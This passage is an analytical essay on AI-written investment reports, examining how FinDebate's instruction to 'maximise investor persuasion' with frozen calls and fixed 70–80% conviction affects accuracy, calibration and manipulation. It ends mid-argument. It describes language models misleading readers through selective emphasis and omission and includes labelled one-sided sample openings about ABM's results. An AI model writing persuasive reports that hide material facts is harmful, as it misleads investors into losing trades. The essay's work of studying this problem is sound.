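# Telling a language model to maximise investor persuasion: what happens to accuracy and calibration in AI-written investment reports

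## How AI-written investment reports are produced and read

In an investment report, an analyst examines a company and advises investors what to do with its shares. Banks and brokerage firms employ people to write these reports. In the last few years, researchers have also built systems that write them using a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Some of these systems settle the buy or sell advice first, then tell the model to make the report as persuasive as it can without changing that advice. *FinDebate* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. The question is how this instruction affects the accuracy of the report and the confidence of its advice.

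### Reports, calls and horizons

A typical report contains facts (such as last quarter's revenue), a narrative that explains them, a forecast of earnings or the share price, a description of the risks, and a recommendation. A reader can check the facts immediately against the company's own documents, but can judge the forecast and the recommendation only after seeing what happens. The narrative may never get a clean test, because two analysts can explain the same revenue figure differently and both explanations can fit it.

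Human analysts draw on a wide range of material. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, examined 46,853 report-company pairs from US analysts and recorded each one's sources (text, tables, figures), topics (the company, its industry, the wider economy) and methods (analysis of past results, valuation, forecasting). Automated systems often start from a single document, the transcript of an earnings call. An earnings call is a quarterly conference call of about an hour in which a listed company's managers present the results and then answer questions from professional analysts.

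*From Facts to Insights* (Goldsack, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of text that usually follow an earnings call. Journalists publish a few lines on the main figures, while analysts write longer reports with more on the outlook and management's expectations. In the samples the paper compared, news summaries averaged about four sentences and reports by J.P. Morgan analysts about nineteen.

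The recommendation, or call, is usually long, short or neutral. A long call recommends buying the share to profit if its price rises. A short call recommends betting that the price will fall. The investor borrows a share, sells it at, say, $100, and hopes to buy it back at $90 and keep the difference. If the price rises to $130 instead, the investor loses $30, and there is no limit to the possible loss. A neutral call means the analyst sees no good reason to do either. Readers may not know these terms. In a 2024 survey of 2,861 US investors, only 23% picked the correct definition of selling short, while 54% picked a wrong one (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025, *Investors in the United States*).

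A call also needs a time horizon. FinDebate's reports give separate calls for the next day, week and month, and these can differ without contradicting each other. A company that disappointed the market this morning might be a Short for the next day but a Long for the next month, if the business is sound and the price is low.

Researchers use different rules to decide whether a prediction was correct. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (Huang, Wang and Chen, 2025) counts a return above 0.55% as a rise and one below −0.50% as a fall. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper by two staff members of Spain's securities regulator, compares each share with the Spanish index over a month. If a share gains 1% while the index gains 3%, a prediction that the share would do well is right under the first rule and wrong under the second.

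### From transcript to report

The simplest method is to give a model the transcript and ask for a report. Cai and colleagues use this as a baseline for their own system, which adds several fairly typical steps.

The system first cuts the source documents into passages. It tries to split them between paragraphs, then between sentences, and between words only if it must, so that each passage makes sense alone. A second model then converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. When the system needs evidence on, say, credit risk, it converts that query in the same way and fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It ties the report to actual sources, but the model receives only the passages that the search finds. If a manager mentions a problem once, in unusual words,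 and the search misses it, the model writes the report without that information. Cai and colleagues note that choices about how to cut the documents and word the queries affect which evidence is retrieved.

The retrieved passages go into a prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes. Prompts commonly combine a system prompt, which sets a role and standing rules, with a user prompt, which sets the particular task. In FinDebate, the system prompt describes a professional with, for example, an analyst's charter, 20 years' experience and previous jobs at leading investment banks. The user prompt supplies a framework for the analysis, a format, a length and the retrieved evidence. The model has none of the experience described, but the description may well change the tone and content of what it writes.

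FinDebate repeats this with five such roles, covering earnings, market prediction, sentiment, valuation and risk. The literature calls each role an "agent", which here just means a language model running under its own prompt. The five agents write in parallel, and a further prompt merges their output into one report with investment calls. A last stage then revises that report under the instruction to persuade.

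Goldsack and colleagues built a similar system earlier, in which the agents took turns. A Writer drafted the report and a Client, playing an investor, asked for changes. An Analyst fetched the previous quarter's earnings from a database, a Psychologist received measurements of the managers' voices from the audio recording, and an Editor checked style and structure. The Writer revised after each round of comments until the Client approved the text or ten rounds had passed.

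Adding the extra roles to the Writer raised the share of a report's words that did not occur in the transcript from about 42% to about 57%. Some of the new material was useful context, such as the previous quarter's earnings, and some was interpretation. On Motorola Solutions, for instance, both versions reported a 13% rise in revenue and a 21% rise in earnings per share, but the version with all the roles added that the revenue growth "substantiates the company's firm market footing" and that the earnings growth reflected "burgeoning profitability". All three evaluators judged this embellished passage insightful, compared with one for the plainer passage.

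Professional analysts also use AI, usually as an assistant. Xue and colleagues studied what happened after the data vendor FactSet added a language-model tool to its platform in December 2023. Relative to other reports, those that cited FactSet came out faster and had 26% more distinct sources, 24% broader topic coverage and 21% more analytical methods. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts, mainly among analysts with heavy workloads. A statistical model with the same inputs showed no such decline, which suggests that the analysts had adequate information but too little attention to give it. Xue and colleagues could see only that a report cited FactSet, not whether its author had used the AI tool, so the link is indirect, but the results suggest that readers shouldn't assume a fuller report is more accurate.

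### Who reads them

The number of retail investors (individuals investing their own money) who rely on AI-written investment text is hard to estimate because surveys use different questions. France's markets regulator, the AMF, surveyed 2,120 adults in autumn 2025, and 11% named AI as a source of information before investing. Among people who hold stock market investments, the figure was 19%. But when the AMF asked holders of investment products whether they used AI to guide or modify their investments, 33% said occasionally and 8% said frequently.

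Younger people report using AI much more. In July 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority polled 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, four in five less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. Of all those polled, 73% knew that AI can be inaccurate, but 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone, and 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information.

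Other figures fall in between. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) cites figures of 19% of retail investors across 13 countries, and 30% in the United States, who use AI tools to select or modify investments. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) found that nearly half of 2,175 retail investors used generative AI. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of around half of all adults in the US and the UK, but this covers financial guidance in general, including how much to save. The share of retail investors who use AI seems to be between a fifth and a half, and well above that among young beginners.

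Most of this is presumably conversation with chatbots, and neither regulator gives a separate figure for full AI-written reports. About three quarters of the investors Lin and colleagues surveyed use research and tools from their own brokerage, more than use any other source. If brokers adopt automated reports, these customers could read them without using a chatbot.

### Four properties of a report

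Suppose a report gives a company's revenue growth as 13% and recommends a Long position for a month, with a conviction level of 75%. A reader can ask four separate questions about the report.

An investment report is persuasive to the extent that it leads readers to accept its recommendation. Researchers measure this by asking readers how convincing they found the report or by observing what they then choose to do, and the two measures may give different results.

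An investment report is factually accurate if its statements agree with the source documents and with the world. If revenue grew by 3% and the report gives a different figure, the report is inaccurate, even if the share price later doubles.

Decision accuracy is the proportion of readers' buy and sell decisions that later prices prove right. It depends on the readers as well as the report, since a reader who rejects a bad call and does the opposite is counted as correct. A single decision is very weak evidence of skill, because share prices move for many reasons that no report covers. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk therefore graded their models' reasoning separately from the returns, to avoid mistaking a lucky month for skill.

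Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. Calls made with 75% conviction should come true about three times in four. A system that states 75% for every call but is right 55% of the time does better than a coin flip but is badly overconfident. A reader who stakes money in proportion to its stated confidence will stake too much.

### From resemblance to persuasion

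Researchers long graded machine-written text by its resemblance to human text. A person writes a reference summary, and a program counts the words and short phrases that the machine's version shares with it. BLEU and ROUGE are the best-known scores of this type. They are easy to compute and repeatable, and they probably work tolerably well for a four-sentence news summary, because there are only so many ways to state the main figures.

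Reference-based metrics suit analyst reports much less well. Goldsack and colleagues had only 26 J.P. Morgan reports to compare against. These all covered calls from 2012 to 2016, reflected the bank's house practices, and could not be freely redistributed. Even with more data, the metrics would give no credit for an original insight that the reference lacks. Huang and colleagues add that a summary can look faithful to its source while omitting a material risk, and that a well-phrased market brief can lead investors into losing trades.

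Goldsack and colleagues asked three postgraduate finance students to compare generated reports with J.P. Morgan's and choose which they would recommend to someone about to make an investment decision. The students preferred the bank's reports 83% of the time and praised their risk assessments and specific forecasts. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the generated report every time when it came first in the prompt and 71% of the time when it came second. Goldsack and colleagues adapted the question from research on argument quality, where judges decide whether they would recommend an argument to a friend who has to give a speech, regardless of their own view of the conclusion. The comparison therefore tested how useful the reports seemed and did not take later share prices into account.

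Huang and colleagues checked investors' decisions against share prices. They gave three experienced investors, and three language models acting as investors, either journalists' market commentary or versions written by GPT-4o, and let them trade only the shares they felt sure about. With the morning briefs, the three people were right between 34% and 40% of the time using the journalists' text and between 40% and 49% using GPT-4o's. They were still wrong more often than right with GPT-4o's text, and the improvement is uncertain because it comes from only three people making few trades.

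The text also affected whether the human investors bought or sold. They made about two purchases for every sale when they read the journalists' morning briefs, and nearly four when they read one of the two GPT-4o versions. Huang and colleagues suggest that model-written prose may be skewed towards good news.

If reports are judged by the decisions readers make, designers have a reason to make them persuasive, because a correct call doesn't help a reader who ignores it. Persuasion is probably also more practical to design for, because designers control the wording but not the share price. Readers can rate a report's persuasiveness the same afternoon, whereas a month-long call takes a month to prove right or wrong.

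Cai and colleagues entered FinDebate in Earnings2Insights, a 2025 contest for reports that guide investment decisions. They evaluated whether a report can "effectively guide and persuade investors to make correct decisions" by collecting experts' Long and Short choices, along with ratings for persuasiveness, clarity and other qualities. That wording combines persuasion and correctness into one goal, but the two go together only when the recommendation is right. If it is wrong, a more persuasive report leads more readers into a losing trade.

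## The instruction to maximise persuasion and keep the recommendation

FinDebate makes its investment recommendations before its last stage, which is meant to make the report persuasive. Cai and colleagues published the system prompts for every stage, and these show what each stage may change and what it must leave alone.

### How FinDebate arrives at a call

The system searches for evidence using fixed lists of terms under four headings: general performance, specialised metrics, sentiment and risk, and comparisons over time and between companies. The sentiment and risk list includes words such as "headwinds" and "uncertainties", so the system does search for bad news. The specialised metrics are mostly for banks (bad loans, deposits, regulatory capital). The contest's transcripts also include companies such as ABM Industries, which cleans and maintains buildings, and for these the bank terms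 probably return little of use.

The five analysts then write long pieces from what the search returned, and three of them have targets of between 1,000 and 1,500 words. They have no live market data, which Cai and colleagues leave for future work. This seriously limits the agent that predicts the next day's price move, because a share usually reacts to the gap between the results and investors' expectations, and a transcript may not record those expectations.

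The analysts' prompts repeatedly require using only what managers said in the call. Four of the five also set confidence at 70–80%, a range that Cai and colleagues describe as realistic.

A synthesiser, acting as a managing director, merges the five pieces and issues the investment calls. It is instructed to write a report "so compelling and accurate" that professionals will make profitable decisions, so persuasion is already a goal at this stage, alongside accuracy. For each horizon, the model fills in a template with a position, a conviction level, an expected direction and reasons. Conviction for the next day must be between 70% and 80%, and 75% is already filled in for the week and the month.

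These numbers are in the prompt before the model sees any evidence. A company with excellent results and one with a mixed quarter both get calls at about 75%, and the template does not allow 55%. The model can choose Neutral if the evidence is weak, but a Neutral call has the same conviction level.

### Trust, Skeptic and Leader

The draft then passes through three more roles, in what Cai and colleagues call a debate.

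The Trust agent adds supporting evidence to the draft, tightens the argument and improves the language. It must keep the draft's persuasive tone and conviction levels, and must never "contradict or weaken" its investment calls.

The Skeptic agent looks for risks and suggests scenarios and hedges (positions that would gain if the main one lost), but it too must preserve every call and conviction level. It is told to improve the discussion of risk "without undermining confidence", and to offer ways of reducing risk "that support the investment thesis".

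The Leader agent combines the two into a final report that "maximizes investor persuasion while preserving all critical professional elements". The agent must also ensure that professional investors "will be convinced to follow the investment guidance".

Suppose the draft recommends a one-month Long position, and the Skeptic finds that the company's largest customer, which accounts for 40% of revenue, hasn't renewed its contract. The Skeptic can add this to the risk section and suggest a hedge, but it can't change the call to Neutral or cut the conviction level from 75% to 60%, even if the missing renewal would justify either.

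The Leader may then play the risk down. Its list of elements to preserve includes the calls, the conviction levels, the "persuasive evidence", the catalysts (events that might move the price), the timelines and the practical guidance. The list doesn't include risks or other evidence against a call, though some risks will probably survive because the Leader must also draw on the Skeptic's work.

### The algorithm line by line

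Cai and colleagues also set out the procedure as a 14-line algorithm. It takes the synthesiser's report, R₀, and the five analysts' work, A. It returns an optimised report, R*, and a log of the debate.

- Lines 1 and 2 check that R₀ has a valid structure and contains recommendations. If it has none, the algorithm returns R₀ unchanged.
- Lines 3 to 5 are the Trust phase, which produces R₁ from R₀ and A. It preserves the core elements and strengthens the evidence.
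- Lines 6 to 8 are the Skeptic phase, which produces R₂ from R₁ and A. It identifies vulnerabilities and keeps the structure intact.
- Lines 9 to 11 are the Leader phase, which produces R* from R₂ and A under two instructions: maximise persuasive power and preserve critical elements.
- Lines 12 and 13 check R* against R₀. If the rewriting has compromised the core, the algorithm discards R* and returns R₀.
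- Line 14 returns R* and the log.

The algorithm can't reverse a call. It stops at line 2, 13 or 14. Lines 2 and 13 return the original report, and line 14 returns a rewrite only after it has passed the check on the report's "core". Cai and colleagues don't define the core or explain how the program tests it, but the prompts suggest that it means mainly the calls. If the Skeptic found a fatal flaw and the Leader changed Long to Short in response, the rewrite would fail the check as damage to the core, and the algorithm would return the original report with its Long call.

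No step described here compares the final report with the transcript. According to the algorithm, the three roles receive only the draft and the analysts' work, not the transcript. A wrong figure would presumably pass if it left the recommendations unchanged.

Each role edits the text once, in turn, without responding to the others. Cai and colleagues compared one round with two and chose one to keep the text on its theme. No step in the debate can lower a conviction level, although they present it as a way to reduce overconfidence.

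### What the Leader maximises

The Leader's instruction amounts to choosing the text of a report R that maximises F(R), the probability that a reader follows the report's calls, while keeping the calls and conviction levels the same as in R₀. The model has no readers to observe, so it doesn't compute F. It writes the kind of text that its training associates with such an instruction.

The conditions require the model to keep each call's direction, horizon and conviction level, and the prompt also requires it to keep the reasons in the call's favour. The model can change everything else, including which facts come first, how much space the risks get, how strong the adjectives are, whether a reassuring sentence follows each warning, and whether an awkward figure appears. Because it can't change the call, it has to raise F through these choices.

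The probability that a call is right, q, appears nowhere in the problem, though it matters a great deal to the reader. Suppose that readers either follow a call or do the opposite, and that they follow right and wrong calls equally often. Then the share of their decisions that prove correct is

qF + (1 − q)(1 − F) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)F.

If q is 0.6, raising F from 0.6 to 0.9 raises decision accuracy from 52% to 58%. If q is 0.4, the same increase lowers it from 48% to 42%. If q is 0.5, F has no effect on decision accuracy.

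Real readers may do better than this, because they may notice weak arguments and follow good calls more often than bad ones. If 60 out of 100 calls are right, a reader who follows 48 of the 60 good calls and 20 of the 40 bad ones, and does the opposite on the rest, makes 68 correct decisions. If more persuasive reports lead the reader to follow every call, the number falls to 60. So extra persuasion can hurt a reader with some judgement if it makes the bad calls as convincing as the good ones, even when the calls are better than chance.

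### The designers' case

There are good reasons to freeze the recommendation before a rewrite. A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and Cai and colleagues point out that the thesis of a long report can also shift during revision. A report whose headline and argument disagree is of little use to an investor. The last three roles also have less information than the analysts who worked from the earnings call itself. If one of them changed Long to Short, the cause might well be a quirk of wording rather than new evidence. An editor who polishes a human analyst's prose isn't expected to change the rating either.

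Cai and colleagues also call for accuracy repeatedly in the prompts. They tell the synthesiser that its effectiveness depends on how accurate the investors' outcomes are, and the Leader that its success depends on "accurate, actionable guidance". They require every addition to be traceable to a verifiable reference. They intended the 70–80% band to guard against overconfidence, and it does at least stop the model from writing 95%. The Skeptic presents risks to readers who might otherwise see none, and who can then decide to invest less.

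The reports also did well with readers. *Earnings2Insights* (Takayanagi, Goldsack and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' overview of the contest, reports that FinDebate came first of twelve teams for both correct decisions and rated persuasiveness.

I think the argument from stability is the best of these, but it only goes so far.

Keeping the recommendation fixed doesn't make it more reliable. If the model would choose Long in six runs out of ten and Short in four, the reader gets whichever call came up in the single run used, at about 75% conviction, with no sign that the choice was close. The constraint blocks all changes to the recommendation, including those made for good reasons.

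The analysts' prompts repeat the promise about references from the system's description, but the prompts for Trust, Skeptic and Leader don't. The Trust agent also has to add evidence without having the transcript. Even an explicit rule may not be enough to prevent invented figures. Sinha, Palacharla and Jagadeeshan (2025), in *Agentic LLMs for Analyst-Style Financial Insights*, told their contest system to use only the data provided, and it still sometimes made figures up.

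The Leader can do little to fulfil its duty to give accurate guidance. It can't change a recommendation that looks wrong or a conviction level that looks too high, so it can control only the accuracy of the surrounding text.

### Where the call comes from

What produced the first recommendation matters if it decides everything that follows. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models favour buying or selling a share when the evidence is evenly balanced. For each of 427 large US companies, one model invented equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell the shares, each predicting a 5% rise or a 5% fall. Six other models then had to choose between buying and selling, ten times per company, with the evidence in random order.

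The preference score is the absolute difference between the number of buys and sells, divided by ten. Nine buys and one sell give 0.8, as do nine sells and one buy. A model choosing at random would average about 0.25. Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.75 and 0.96 depending on the industry, and DeepSeek-V3 between 0.63 and 0.84, so both usually repeated the same choice when the evidence was evenly balanced. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48, not far above the random average.

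Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer large companies. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. But the score doesn't distinguish buying from selling, so it shows only that the model leans more strongly one way on large companies, not that it leans towards buying them. A separate test did measure direction, by setting arguments for buying shares that had fallen against arguments for buying shares that had risen. All six models chose the arguments for fallen shares more often, though for two of them the difference could be chance.

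The researchers then strengthened the evidence against each model's preference. When the models saw only opposing evidence, they almost always reversed their choice. They reversed much less often when the evidence was mixed, even though the opposing reasons always outnumbered the supporting ones. In another version, each side had the same number of reasons, but the opposing reasons predicted a 15% move and the supporting ones 5%. Most models still reversed less than 60% of the time.

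Cai and colleagues ran FinDebate on one of these six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on relatives of three others. A FinDebate recommendation may therefore partly reflect a leaning the model had before it received the transcript. The later roles would then collect arguments for that leaning, and the reader would see a well-reasoned case without knowing that another model might have argued the opposite from the same transcript.

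It's unclear how large this effect would be in practice. Lee and colleagues used invented evidence, reduced its strength to a single number and allowed no neutral choice. Real earnings calls are often clearly good or bad, which leaves less room for a model's leaning to affect the recommendation. The leaning probably matters most after mixed results, when 75% conviction is also hardest to justify.

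### What Cai and colleagues tested

To evaluate the reports, Cai and colleagues sampled 15 of the contest's 64 earnings calls and had GPT-4o score each report from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on eight criteria. Three concern the writing: readability, coherence, and how far the text goes beyond repeating raw data. The other five are coverage of key financial points, background context, management's sentiment, the future outlook, and factual accuracy.

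They ran the full system on five models, and also ran it without the Trust, Skeptic and Leader stage.

| Model writing the reports | Without debate | With debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.39 | 3.58 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.32 | 3.50 | 0.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.24 | 3.41 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.10 | 3.39 | 0.29 |

The full system scored about 0.6 points higher than a single plain prompt, which scored between 2.77 and 3.03, and the debate stage accounted for about a third of that gain. All five models showed the gain, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one of them. GPT-4o judged some of its own reports but did not rank them first.

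The scores don't show what happened to factual accuracy, because Cai and colleagues report only one combined figure for the eight criteria. If that figure is a plain average, accuracy could fall by a point while the other seven criteria rose by 0.4 each, and the average would still rise by about 0.2, roughly the gain in the table. Accuracy could equally have improved. None of the eight criteria covers whether the calls came true or whether the conviction levels fitted the evidence.

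The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the instruction to persuade, because removing the debate stage removes the persuasion wording together with the extra evidence, the discussion of risk and three rounds of editing. The version without debate still includes some instruction to persuade, since the synthesiser's prompt asks for a compelling report. Cai and colleagues never ran the same three roles with only the persuasion lines deleted, so we can't tell from their results what effect those lines had.

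### How other entrants worded the task

The teams aimed to persuade investors partly because of the contest. Takayanagi and colleagues write that useful systems must persuade investors to act, although they rank the entries mainly by whether readers' decisions prove correct. The teams combined these two aims in different ways.

Prasanna and Su (2025), in *LangKG at the FinNLP 2025*, told their model to write a report that would "convince human investors to make profitable and correct" decisions. The correct decision isn't yet known when the model writes, so in practice the model can only argue for the call it judges most likely to be right. This makes the goal less of an improvement on FinDebate's than it seems, even though it asks for persuasion only when the call is right. The word "correct" may still help if it leads the model to choose more carefully.

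Other parts of the LangKG prompt probably matter more. The model chooses its calls as it writes, since no earlier stage has fixed them. The prompt warns against optimism based only on managers' confident tone, and requires one line on what would change the recommendation. It also sets a conviction scale from 0% to 100% and describes the evidence for each band. For example, 50–69% is for mixed signals and a smaller position. The scale is flawed because its lowest band stands for strong negative signals and a possible Short, so a reader who took 20% as the chance of being right would mistake a confident Short call for a very doubtful one.

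Rallabandi, Kohli and colleagues (2025), in *Jetsons at the FinNLP-2025*, asked their writer to "be objective, but persuasive", with the goal of maximising the accuracy of readers' decisions. The writer also had to acknowledge missing or uncertain data and explain how it affected the analysis. In one version of their system, a panel of sceptical reviewers checked the report against the transcript and could reject it. After three rounds, the system used the latest draft even if the panel had rejected it.

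A second version split the review among a financial expert, a risk analyst and a persuasion expert, and a rewriter then acted on all their comments. The persuasion expert could approve the report or ask for a more convincing one, but its prompt did not cover a report that was already too convincing. The financial expert's prompt included the report but not the transcript, so the agent could check whether the figures agreed with each other but not whether they matched the call. Unlike FinDebate, neither version forbade changing the recommendation.

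*Structured Adversarial Synthesis* (Sadhu, Patra and Basu, 2025) offers the clearest contrast with FinDebate. Its system holds the debate before choosing a side, so criticism can change the recommendation, which it can't do in FinDebate. A Bull agent argues for the share and a Bear agent argues against it, each presenting every fact in the way that suits its case. A third agent questions both, and they reply. A judge then picks the winner on logic and evidence, another agent looks for the biggest remaining weakness in the winning case, and a final agent writes the report.

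The judge must choose Bull or Bear and cannot declare a draw. The final agent then adopts the winning argument as its own, includes the remaining weakness, and must never mention the debate. A narrow win could therefore produce as firm a report as an easy one, though readers might find it useful to know how close the debate was.

Some teams, including Tan, Liu and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Investment Guidance*, used prompts with no instruction to persuade. Tan, Liu and colleagues adapted the roles that Goldsack and colleagues had used, and their agent playing the investor "requires accurate investment and market analysis data". The contest's model judge still gave their reports the highest average score of any team, on a set of qualities that included persuasiveness.

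In *Meta Prompting for Analyst Report Generation*, Chatwal, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) used a very small model, with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They gave it a prompt template with instructions to extract the key figures, assess the tone, identify strategic signals, write a report and recommend Long or Short. The team came second for correct decisions, just behind FinDebate. These results suggest that a system can compete without being told to persuade anyone, but they can't isolate the effect of the prompt's wording because the entries also differ in their models, data and structure.

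## Persuading with true statements: evidence, emphasis and manipulation

FinDebate's Leader agent can't change a recommendation, but it can choose which facts come first and how much space the others get. A model with that freedom can mislead a reader without writing any false figures. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this is manipulation or ordinary advocacy.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

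*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence intended to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and the persuader is open about the goal. It succeeds only if the person finds the evidence convincing after examining it.

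Manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. Deception is a form of manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes false beliefs. These definitions draw on several philosophers, including Robert Noggle, who holds that manipulation can induce a "faulty mental state", such as a false belief or an inappropriate emotion.

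Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as harmful even when it benefits the person manipulated. If a report frightens an investor into selling a share that later collapses, it saves the investor money but prevents them from making a reasoned decision. A correct recommendation therefore doesn't by itself excuse the way a report argued for it.

Selective emphasis and misleading omission also matter for investment reports. Selective emphasis means giving the true facts that favour a conclusion more prominence than their importance warrants. *ASSERT* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing AI systems, uses "misleading omission" to mean a selectively incomplete response that creates "a material false impression", roughly one that matters to what the reader does next. Incompleteness alone doesn't qualify, since every summary leaves something out.

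### One quarter's results, told three ways

Cai and colleagues reproduce an example from the contest's data that pairs ABM Industries' September 2021 earnings call with a short reference summary. According to the summary, ABM had adjusted earnings of $0.90 a share and a GAAP loss of $0.20 a share. Revenue rose 10.7% to $1.54 billion, and the company raised its guidance (its forecast) for full-year adjusted earnings to between $3.45 and $3.55 a share.

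GAAP stands for generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules for company accounts. Adjusted earnings start from the GAAP figure and leave out items that managers consider unusual or unrepresentative of the business. This can help investors see how the ordinary business is doing, but the managers choose what to leave out. ABM (2021) published the steps between its two figures:

| Item | $ million |
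|---|---|
| GAAP loss from continuing operations | −13.7 |
| Add back legal costs and settlements | +114.9 |
| Add back a write-off of unused software | +9.1 |
| Add back acquisition costs | +2.6 |
| Remove a gain on earlier years' insurance claims | −26.1 |
| Tax effect of these changes | −25.4 |
| Adjusted income (after rounding) | 61.3 |

Nearly all of the legal item is a $112.9 million reserve to settle a lawsuit. ABM's investor slides list the reserve's after-tax cost as $83.9 million, or about $1.24 a share. Without the reserve, ABM would have earned about $1.04 a share under GAAP. That is more than the adjusted figure, which also excludes the insurance gain, so the adjusted figure is not especially flattering here. The reference summary leaves out the lawsuit, so its readers see an adjusted profit and a GAAP loss with no explanation of the difference.

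The three openings below are illustrations written for this comparison, not output from FinDebate.

> *Illustration, Long:* ABM had a strong quarter. Revenue rose 10.7% to $1.54 billion, adjusted earnings reached $0.90 a share, and management raised its full-year guidance. We recommend a Long position.

> *Illustration, Short:* ABM lost $0.20 a share last quarter, even though revenue rose 10.7%. Management raised its guidance, but only for a measure of earnings that leaves out the cost that caused the loss. We recommend a Short position.

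> *Illustration, balanced:* ABM earned $0.90 a share on an adjusted basis but lost $0.20 under standard accounting rules, mainly because it set aside money to settle a lawsuit. Revenue rose 10.7% and management raised its adjusted guidance. The case for a Long position depends on whether the legal cost is a one-off and how much of the good news the share price already reflects.

The factual statements in all three openings are true. A reader of the Long opening will probably believe that ABM made a profit of $0.90 a share, and won't learn that it reported a loss. A reader of the Short opening will probably believe that ABM loses money on its ordinary business even as sales grow, which is false. A reader of the balanced opening will learn that the business is profitable, that it has a large legal bill, and that the share price is an open question.

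The Short opening contains a misleading omission under *ASSERT*'s definition, because leaving out the lawsuit creates a false impression about something important. The Long opening is harder to classify because it can mislead one reader and not another. A professional who sees the word "adjusted" knows to look for the GAAP figure, while a beginner may not know that another figure exists.

Trade publications made similar choices at the time. *ABM Reports Rise in 3rd-Quarter Revenue* (2021), from the cleaning-industry association ISSA, gives net income from continuing operations of $0.90 a share and doesn't mention the loss of $0.20 a share. The $0.90 was an adjusted figure, so leaving out the word "adjusted" made the statement false. *ABM Posts 3Q Double-Digit Revenue Hike* gives the loss and compares it with a profit of $0.83 a share a year earlier.

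The balanced opening also leaves things out. The 10.7% growth is measured against May to July 2020, early in the pandemic, and over nine months ABM's revenue grew by only 0.7%. ABM had already made $2.73 a share in adjusted earnings over those nine months, so its raised guidance implied between $0.72 and $0.82 for the final quarter, below the $0.90 it had just reported. A writer could fairly include these figures in a short opening or leave them out, but an instruction to maximise persuasion pushes the writer towards whichever choice is more persuasive.

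### Where the boundaries are disputed

Under some definitions, neither one-sided opening would count as deceptive, because neither makes a false claim. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), on which Akbulut and colleagues build, describes deception as generally a matter of successfully claiming that false things are true, or that true things are false. Manipulation is a wider category that can include arranging true statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Noggle revised in 2026, notes that even accurate information might manipulate people through the choice of what to present. Its list of familiar manipulative tactics includes exaggerating the advantages of one option and understating those of the other.

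A writer who orders facts to mislead readers is responsible for that choice, even though some fact has to come first. A defender of the Long opening could reply that every report therefore steers its readers a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of defence with the example of a passenger in a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

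Researchers also disagree about whether deception requires intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Hiding ABM's loss could meet this definition, but someone would have to establish what the model believed and intended. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) does not require intent, which makes its definition easier to apply but broader than the everyday meaning of deception. The review suggests that "misleading output" might be a better name for the unintended cases.

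Another proposal defines manipulation as influence that its target doesn't notice. An investor who reads a broker's report knows that it recommends a share, but probably doesn't know that the prompt told the model to maximise persuasion. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that this definition has to specify what must stay hidden, whether the goal, the psychological mechanism or the way the text was produced. If it is the way the text was produced, any unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative, which seems too broad. The definition also leaves out manipulation that people can easily notice, such as nagging and guilt trips.

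Klenk prefers a criterion of indifference, under which a persuader manipulates by using whatever method works, without regard to whether it shows the other person genuine reasons. This seems the most useful test for FinDebate because it can be applied to the instructions without a theory of the model's mind. The Leader is told to maximise persuasion whether the evidence for the recommendation is strong or weak, which looks like indifference. But the system's prompts also require accuracy and evidence from the earnings call, so the indifference is at most partial.

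Shlomo Cohen, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, argues that manipulation is a matter of degree, with clear cases at each end and no sharp boundary between them. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, identifying the particular feature people object to matters more than agreeing on a definition. For an investment report, that feature is a gap between how convincing the text is and how good its reasons are.

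Standard measures of manipulation can also easily miss this gap. In their experiment on steering people's choices, Akbulut and colleagues counted eight cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Selective emphasis isn't one of them, so the count would miss both one-sided ABM openings. Even the information cards in their control condition favoured one option.

### Does a convincing report count as evidence?

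Suppose a reader thinks that a Long call has a 60% chance of being right, then reads a report on it and finds the report convincing. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the reader should change that estimate:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(convincing | call is right) ÷ P(convincing | call is wrong)

The last part of the formula is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often reports on right calls convince the reader with how often reports on wrong calls do. The argument that convincing prose tells a reader nothing has three premises:

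1. The reader starts at 60%, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.
2. The writer can make wrong calls as convincing as right ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1.
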